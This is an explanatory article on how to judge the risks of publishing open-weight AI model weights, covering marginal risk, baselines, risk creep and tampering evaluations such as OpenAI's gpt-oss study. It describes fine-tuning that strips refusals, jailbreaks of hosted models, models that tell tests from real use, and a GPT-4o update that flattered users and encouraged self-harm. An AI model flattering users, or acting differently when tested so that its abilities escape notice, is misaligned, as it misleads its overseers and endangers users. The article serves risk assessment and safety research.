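# Evidence standards in assessing the risks of releasing open-weight AI models

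## Open-weight release and the question a risk assessment must answer

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed-weight model stays on machines that its developer controls, and people use it through a service such as a chatbot. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so developers, governments and researchers argue about how much should be known about a model's dangers before its release. An evidence standard is a rule, set in advance, that specifies how much must be known.

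### What a download contains

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, defines weights as the learned values that, combined with a model's architecture, turn an input into an output. The architecture is the layout of the calculation. The weights are the expensive part of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending and pays only for the hardware to run the model.

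Someone who downloads the model can run it privately, so the developer never sees the prompts or answers. A hospital may want this to protect patient records, and a fraudster to avoid detection. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of new examples to adapt its weights to a new task. Bengio and colleagues give minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as uses. Fine-tuning on different examples can also teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models already in circulation have had their safeguards removed this way.

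Finally, the downloader can pass the altered copy on, so even the largest models, which few people have the computers and skill to modify, can reach many people in altered form. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort possible users into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like a model developer's. They accept that modifying a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. But a professional team needs to strip the safeguards only once. After it uploads the result, an ordinary user can download and run it, on rented hardware if the model is large.

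The Open Source Initiative reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the code and information about the training data as well as the weights, and most open-weight models come without these. Meta's Llama licence also restricts what users may do, but a licence cannot physically stop someone from breaking its terms on their own computer. Some companies keep the weights closed but let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. Customers have used such services to override safeguards, but the company can monitor them and cut off their access. For misuse, the important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded.

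### Which safeguards survive publication

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the model, most importantly a tendency to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, including filters that screen prompts and replies, staff who look for patterns of abuse, identity checks, and account bans.

Everything in the second group depends on the developer standing between the user and the model. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, and honest businesses may want them, but a user who does not want a filter can leave it off. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA describes safeguards run by the provider as "no longer universally enforceable" for open-weight models. The joint paper also insists that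 openness alone does not determine a system's risk, which seems right for a company that installs its own controls but is less reassuring about people who want none.

Safeguards trained into a model are released with its weights, but users can train them out again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen examples and a few minutes of work are enough to undo even current fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make them difficult to remove.

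Leaving dangerous material out of the training data withstands hostile fine-tuning better than defences added after training, because the model never learns the material. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found it more than ten times as effective. But Tse and colleagues point out that a user can give the model the missing information through a search tool. Casper and colleagues cite a failed attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, and they leave open whether filtering can help prevent hacking at all, since attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

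### A decision that runs one way

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that people were downloading over three million times a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops casual users and slows the spread, but copies on private disks remain.

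Tse and colleagues describe the asymmetry in terms of options, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After launching a closed model, the developer can keep gathering evidence by watching real use, and a mistaken launch does harm until somebody notices and corrects it. After an open-weight release, new evidence can still improve the next release and warn defenders, but it cannot reverse the decision to release. Evidence gathered beforehand therefore has to reveal problems that monitoring could catch after the launch of a closed model. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 follows this reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, it judges the release of weights separately from access through the company's website and programming interface.

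Irreversibility does not settle whether to release. Waiting keeps both options alive, but the people who would have used the model pay for the wait. The contrast with closed models is also less than perfect, since a cyberattack that someone carries out with a hosted model stays carried out, and thieves could turn a closed model into an open one. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.)

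Closed-weight models provide early evidence of roughly what open-weight models will be able to do. Capability lag is the time between a closed-weight model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders can prepare while the developer of the closed model can still restrict its use. The lag varies by task, and a shorter lag leaves less time to prepare.

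### From capability to harm

A dangerous capability is some way from a harmful event. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work from the research organisation SaferAI, criticise AI companies for setting limits on capabilities and treating these as limits on risk. They break the risk from one type of attack into the number of people attempting it, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every necessary step, and the damage from a completed attack. In symbols, the expected yearly harm is

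$$H = N \times a \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of actors, $a$ the attempts per actor, each $p$ the chance of getting through one step after the earlier ones have succeeded, and $D$ the damage.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 criminals each attempt five attacks a year. An attack requires three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each successful attack costs the victim $2 million, so the 1,000 attempts produce ten successes and $20 million in harm a year. If a model doubles the chance of success at the second step and all 200 criminals can use it freely, the annual harm rises to $40 million.

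The risk also depends on whether attackers can use the model freely. SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), describes this factor as a multiplier, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the capability. If a hosted service's filters and bans keep out nine in ten criminals, the model in the example adds $2 million a year instead of $20 million. The study leaves the multiplier out, on the ground that determined users can currently jailbreak even the best closed models. If that is correct, publishing weights increases attackers' access by less than the example suggests. How much less is one of the main points of disagreement between people who favour openness and people who fear it.

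A full assessment has to cover six links, and tests of a model reach only some of them.

| Link | What an assessor needs to know | What a test of the model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the dangerous task, or a part of it? | A good deal, though mostly a minimum |
| Access | Can a hostile user get at that capability without restriction? | How cheaply the safeguards come off |
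| Willing actor | Who would try, and how often? | Nothing |
| Other steps | Can that person get materials, stay hidden and finish the job? | Little, unless people take part in the test |
| Defences | Would screening, software patches or police stop the attempt? | Very little |
| Scale of harm | How much damage follows a success? | Nothing |

Even on capability, a poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot demonstrate safety. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Krueger and argues that evaluations routinely leave their assumptions about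 the willing actor unstated. These assumptions matter because a model that would not help a trained team much could still help a beginner a great deal. Zhang proposes writing down beforehand the imagined attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Defences vary by place and date. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and where they all do so, a model's advice on building a virus is less useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same model can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. The effect of defences would be hard to quantify because Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related threats. For many of the links, SaferAI's method falls back on structured estimates from experts, who give a range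 instead of a single figure. That is respectable practice in nuclear safety, but it means that a calculation can combine a precise test score with educated guesses for all the other terms.

An assessment also has to count the benefits of release. Open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and build products without depending on a handful of suppliers. Defenders can run the models on their own systems, and researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights. Bengio and colleagues judge that such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this passage but omit the condition about capability. Release also lets outsiders check the developer's claims, but this evidence arrives after the decision to release unless the developer gives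 auditors full access to the weights beforehand, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends.

### The four parts of an evidence standard

An evidence standard specifies what kind of evidence is required, how strong it must be, who supplies it, and what happens if it is missing. The evidence might come from a written exam for the model, an attack on a simulated network, or a trial with human volunteers. Its strength is how sure the result must make us. Murray and colleagues quote an unusually exact example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

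Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of its Inkling models in 2026 and explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It relied on internal tests, outside attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do. The evidence had to be strong enough to support a judgement that release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations supplied part of the evidence, but the company drew the conclusion. Where evidence is missing, its stated policy is to wait to widen access until the evidence supports it.

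In a hypothetical example, the developer of a model called Heron gave 100 hacking tasks to the version it intends to publish. Heron solved 31, and the best open-weight model already available solved 29. Nobody fine-tuned Heron before the test, and nobody outside the company has seen the model.

Under a lenient standard, the developer might have to run a comparison on such tasks and find no statistically clear increase over existing open-weight models. The weights could then be released unless someone produced contrary evidence. Heron passes easily, because a difference of two tasks in a hundred is well within chance.

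A strict standard might require an outside laboratory with full access to test a version of Heron fine-tuned for hacking and show with 95% confidence that Heron is at most five percentage points better than what is already available. Heron fails this standard because no such report exists, and its weights would stay private until one does. The existing result would be too weak in any case. If one treats the two models' results as independent, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 11 points worse to about 15 points better, which does not rule out a gap of more than five. Narrowing the range enough would take roughly 1,800 tasks per model, assuming the true gap is two points.

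Heron is the same model under both standards, and nobody has found it dangerous under either. If the strict standard kept all its testing requirements but allowed the weights to be released when no report had arrived by the launch date, the developer could release Heron on schedule without commissioning the test.

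## Marginal risk: the added danger compared with what is already available

Both standards for Heron compared it with open-weight models that people could already download, and neither required an estimate of all the harm people might do with it. Such comparisons measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, found "high-level consensus" that this is the right way to judge openness. People agree much less about what to compare a release with, and that choice can reverse the conclusion about its risk.

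### Harm with the release minus harm without it

Marginal risk is the harm expected if the release goes ahead minus the harm expected if it does not:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

where $H$ is the harm over some stated period, such as a year.

In the earlier example of 200 criminals, attacks cost victims $20 million a year without the model and $40 million once all the criminals could use it freely, so the marginal risk is $20 million a year. It would be negative if the model helped defenders more than attackers, and the 2025 report's definition allows for that.

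Murray and colleagues also begin by estimating every term in the risk calculation for a world without language models, using historical frequencies and incident reports. They then estimate what the models add. This method works for crimes with a long record, but they note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no historical baseline.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call marginal risk a generally sensible measure. They consider it easier to assess than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. A tester can compare two models on the same tasks without knowing how many terrorists there are. But someone still has to estimate how much harm the difference in results would cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends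 stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

### The six steps of the 2024 framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst applies it to one kind of deliberate misuse at a time:

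1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse goes on without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the added risk, over and above what attackers could already do and what defenders already stop.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, given that defenders adapt and can use the same models.
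6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Steps 2 and 3 keep an analyst from counting existing dangers as new ones. If a model outputs biology information that is also on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk. A scam email written by a model still has to get past the same filter that catches scam emails written by people.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse. The studies were Hazell (2023) on spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the victim); Seger et al. (2023) on cyberattacks; Musser (2023) on disinformation; Gopal et al. (2023) on biological weapons; Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on scams using cloned voices; Lakatos (2023) on sexual images altered without consent; and Thiel et al. (2023) on child sexual abuse material.

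| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell (spear phishing) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Seger et al. (cyberattacks) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Musser (disinformation) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gopal et al. (biological weapons) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
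| Ovadya and Whittlestone (voice cloning) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lakatos (altered sexual images) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Thiel et al. (child sexual abuse material) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the studies identified a clear threat but did not show that open models had made it worse. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not estimate the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. Gopal et al. described untrained people obtaining pandemic pathogens, but did not compare the model's help with what is already on the internet. Thiel et al. did assess marginal risk. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied, and that most of the generated material came from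 Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model whose watermarking users had disabled.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for most of these misuses. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but is not enough on its own to show increased risk. It also does not show that the risk is low. The sample is also small, with one study per misuse, and studies could be included even if they did not compare open models with anything. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper includes the reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

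This was the evidence as of February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open language model. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from that year in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Neither result is a substitute for testing a much stronger model.

### One misuse through all six steps

Kapoor and colleagues worked two cases in full themselves. One is the sexual alteration of images of real people without their consent.

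Individuals, and groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, make sexualised images of acquaintances and public figures without their consent. People did this before open-weight models existed, first with Photoshop and then with face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely, although social media platforms could remove images and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated removals between them.

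The evidence of added risk was strong. Over the previous two years, people had used open models to make vast numbers of such images, and there were documented incidents with real victims. An open image model can also be fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Once someone shares the fine-tuned model, using it takes far less skill than using Photoshop. The company behind a closed-weight model can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily bypass the block.

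On ease of defence, Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of models that run on a phone, but feasible to act against versions built to make the images and against the images' distribution. They doubted that new laws would work well where people share images anonymously or through encrypted channels. They also listed as an uncertainty that users would keep misusing models already released even if later ones had robust safeguards. They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk and that plausible defences seemed difficult.

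In the other case, automated searching for software vulnerabilities, Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had long had tools for it, the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems with better access. They stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so a reader in 2026 knows to recheck it before relying on their conclusion.

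Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the six steps as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. The steps include no way to weigh benefits against risks and do not cover unforeseen dangers. The image case also shows that marginal risk depends on the baseline. Open image models added a lot of risk compared with Photoshop, but a new model adds little compared with similar open models that people already misuse. Its developer could therefore truthfully report a low marginal risk.

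### One model against several baselines

A baseline is the existing model, tool or situation that an assessor compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues allow web search, closed-weight models and other reference points as baselines. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the company's own previous model, a competitor's model, and the state of the world at an earlier date.

In this example, which uses invented figures, Heron's developer may publish the weights if Heron solves at most five more of the 100 hacking tasks than the baseline does. For simplicity, we assume that the scores accurately measure what the models can do, and that a beginner with a model solves exactly the tasks the model can solve.

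| Baseline | Tasks solved | Difference for Heron (31 solved) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with web search only | 12 | +19 | Fail |
| Best model available at the end of 2023 | 9 | +22 | Fail |
| Best existing open-weight model | 29 | +2 | Pass |
| Best closed-weight model, safeguards removed | 44 | −13 | Pass |
| Same closed-weight model, safeguards working | 15 | +16 | Fail |

Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, that other open-weight models did about as well, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. On this test, gpt-oss adds almost nothing to what other models already offer, but it would probably add a good deal to what a beginner could do with a search engine.

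Developers use different baselines to measure marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, surveyed its members' policies in June 2025 and found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, Microsoft counted the open-weight models then available, and Meta considered whether a model enabled an outcome that existing tools, including other advanced models, did not. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar mix of baselines. An evidence standard that requires "no significant added risk" has to name the baseline before testing starts, because a developer who can choose it after seeing the scores can usually find one that lets the model pass.

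### When the baseline moves

If its developer publishes Heron, Heron becomes the best existing open-weight model, and the developer of the next model only has to show that it is not much worse than Heron. Suppose each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the last one. Each step looks negligible, but the steps compound:

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

The total has risen by 63%. If attacks cost $20 million a year at the start, they now cost about $32.6 million. A single release that caused this increase would far exceed a 5% limit.

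The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that limiting the risk each release may add does not limit the total, because it does not limit the number of releases. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can progress at the same pace through smaller, more frequent releases. Ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month together add about 10%.

A weak test makes the problem worse. The lenient standard for Heron required only no statistically clear increase over existing models. With 100 tasks per model and scores around 30, an increase is statistically clear only if it reaches about 13 points. Ten releases could therefore all pass while each solved five more tasks than the last, raising the score from 29 to 79. Setting the limit in absolute terms slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If each release may add $1 million in yearly harm, the total after ten is $30 million.

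The objection has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial ones, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models relied on "a moving target". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and rejects any policy that makes an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one. Open weights also make the baseline harder to lower, because copies stay in circulation.

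Still, the arithmetic shows what a rule would permit, and the 5% is an assumption. None of these works measures whether harm rose by 63%, or by any other amount, over a real sequence of releases. New models may mostly replace old ones in the hands of the same criminals, and defences may improve in the meantime. Finding out how much harm rose would require measuring total risk, which a rule about individual releases does not require.

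### Fixed dates, running totals and what others will do

A baseline fixed at a past date prevents the creep. If total risk may rise no more than 20% above its level at the end of 2023, three releases of 5% each bring it to about 16% and the fourth takes it over the limit. But a fixed baseline gets less informative with age. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unconnected with AI, and that a developer who keeps to the old standard may be at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on. Compared with the 2023 model, Heron exceeds the allowed margin by 17 points, even though anyone can already download a model almost as good. Eventually every useful model would fail, including those that add no risk beyond that of models already available, and the test would no longer help anyone choose between releases.

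Cumulative accounting tries to keep both comparisons. The developer reports how much risk the new model adds to that from today's models, and somebody keeps a running total of the risk added since the fixed date, lowering it when defences improve. Chen and Alaga recommend part of this approach. They say developers should state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. Finding someone to keep the total is hard because a single company knows little about its competitors' models. Even its own can be difficult to assess. Williams and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model required them. A cap on the total would also reward whoever released first, since later developers would have no allowance left. The LessWrong post mentions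 limiting the rate of increase instead, but its author had not seen anybody propose this.

The strongest defence of the moving baseline is that withholding one model changes little if other developers release similar ones. In their 2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could relax their safeguards if a competitor had a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the overall risk.

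A commenter on the LessWrong post gives an example about extreme risks that supports this view. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever system is built first has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is about 89%. If one developer drops out, it falls only to about 86%, so each can say that its own contribution is under three percentage points. If all three stop, it falls to zero. The post's author accepted that his first estimate of a single developer's contribution had been too simple. But his main complaint still holds, because judging each developer separately leaves out what they could achieve by agreeing to stop.

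Williams and colleagues compare the legal position to a case in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. Meta's 2025 policy allows a defence like the mine owners', because a model reaches the highest risk level only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so if either of two models would be enough, neither reaches that level.

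The claim that others will release an equivalent model is also a forecast, and the added harm depends on when they would do so. Suppose a release adds $20 million a year in harm, and someone else would have released an equivalent model nine months later. The release then adds about $15 million in total, rather than $20 million every year. If the model were withheld, defenders could use those nine months to prepare. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count their competitors' unreleased models when assessing marginal risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

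Even when an equivalent model is already available, a second one can add risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk to stay the same: criminals know about the existing model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using the two together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. These conditions don't apply to accidents, because bad medical advice from a model does more harm as more people use the model, whatever other models are available.

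So the reply has some force when a close substitute is already public and easy to use, but much less when the substitute is only expected. It also applies only to what one developer would achieve by refusing to release a model. If the accumulated risk is too high, a small marginal risk from the next release is a reason to strengthen defences or seek an agreement among developers, but it does not show that the total is acceptable.

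### Closed-weight models as a baseline

The strongest closed-weight model is an attractive baseline for the developer of an open-weight one because it usually scores higher. In the table above, Heron passes easily against the closed-weight model with its safeguards removed but fails against the same model with its safeguards working. People outside the company normally get only the version with safeguards, and its monitoring and account bans do not carry over to Heron. Because such controls are lost, Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set lower capability thresholds for further action than developers of closed ones do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites irreversibility as a separate reason not to use other available models as the only comparison.

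Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. They want the assessor to examine how well its safeguards work. This is difficult in a field like vulnerability research, where an attacker and a security engineer may type the same question. In their example, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both found the flaw in a piece of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an initiative that collected over 60,000 attacks in which people got leading models to break their companies' rules.

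The added danger of publishing the weights depends on how many attackers already get past a hosted service's safeguards. In the example of the 200 criminals, a hosted service that let through one in ten added $2 million a year, so publishing the weights would add another $18 million. If half get through, publication adds $10 million, and if all do, it adds nothing. The share can also change after launch, since a provider can close a loophole or ban an account.

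As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. A successful jailbreak in a laboratory shows that a safeguard can fail once. To use a closed model as a baseline, an assessor would need to know how much of a complete attack a determined criminal could carry out through the hosted service before the provider noticed.

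## Testing a model as someone could modify it

The comparisons above depend on Heron's score of 31, which came from the version its developer plans to publish. Anyone who downloads Heron can modify it. In a tampering evaluation, testers first modify the weights as a hostile user might, then measure what the model can do.

### Why the published version scores too low

A test that grades answers counts a refusal as a failure, so it can make a model look much less capable than it is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The released model scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, but it beat the experts after OpenAI trained it further.

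Fine-tuning can also add abilities that the published model lacks. A hostile user can train the model on material from the relevant field. An honest user may do the same by accident because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, training a model for general science or security work can improve its dangerous skills.

A test result applies to one set of weights, and people soon make many modified versions of a popular release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a model that passes its evaluation, after which people make modified copies that would have failed, with no mechanism for testing the copies before use. People then modify those copies, and with each round the models they run differ more from the one the developer tested.

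Tampering evaluations can measure a model's ceiling, which is how well it performs after someone has done their best to make it dangerous, or its resistance, which is how much work that takes. OpenAI measured the ceiling for gpt-oss, while most research on tamper-resistant safeguards measures resistance. If a model has weak resistance but a harmless ceiling, an attacker would gain little by removing its safeguards.

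The ceiling has a simple definition. Let $S(m, b)$ be the score a model reaches after someone modifies it by method $m$ at cost $b$. For an attacker who can spend up to $B$, the worst case is

$$W(B) = \max_{m \in M,\; b \le B} S(m, b)$$

where $M$ is the set of all methods the attacker could use, including leaving the model alone. Testers can only try some of the methods in $M$, so apart from random error their best score is at most $W(B)$. Testing only the published version means trying a single method, the one that changes nothing. Each further method can raise the estimate and cannot lower it.

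Even a perfect estimate of how capable a modified model could become would miss some dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, a risk that tests of the open model's own hacking or biology skills would not measure.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, beyond its usual tests, the company investigated whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company also investigated whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

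Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could otherwise get. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning in that category because they judged the model far from High and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

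The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

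The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, drawing on public and internal datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built extra training material for that skill.

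For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but they blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the hardest challenges, which were professional-level, for the final test.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed-weight model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. They did not fine-tune the three open-weight models.

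The main biology results were as follows.

| Test | Human expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80%, the experts' most common answers | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | 54%, an expert at the 80th percentile | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
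| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | Worse | Within random error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | The 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | Worse | Better by a statistically clear margin |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

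Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the range of random error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also built five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack, and every model scored 0% on them without hints. The published gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, since the model did not try it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

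The researchers then tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, including training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again, fitting the curve

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts, $p$ is the success rate of one attempt, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail in the same way. If attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think that might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed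 on a live network.

The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. The researchers wrote that the study "contributed to our decision to openly release the model", but they did not claim that it settled the overall level of risk, which OpenAI also judges on other evidence.

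### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

OpenAI designed the test, ran most of it, set the threshold and decided that the model fell below it, but outsiders had some influence. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. Some of the changes mattered. After METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, for example, OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and reran every model on it.

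In the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it removed one passage comparing the published study with an earlier draft.

METR could not get a clear definition of High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, and OpenAI still classed it as below High. Doing worse than o3 is therefore reassuring only to someone who trusts OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High, and nobody outside the company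 can check that judgement against the thresholds.

Özcan and colleagues called the comparison with other open models a moving target. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so they are missing from those four tests. The comparison also tended to overstate the risk gpt-oss added, because gpt-oss had extra training and a browser while its rivals mostly had neither. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rivals could do after similar treatment. This makes their finding of a small marginal risk more believable, but the comparison doesn't measure total risk, and they too warn of risk creep.

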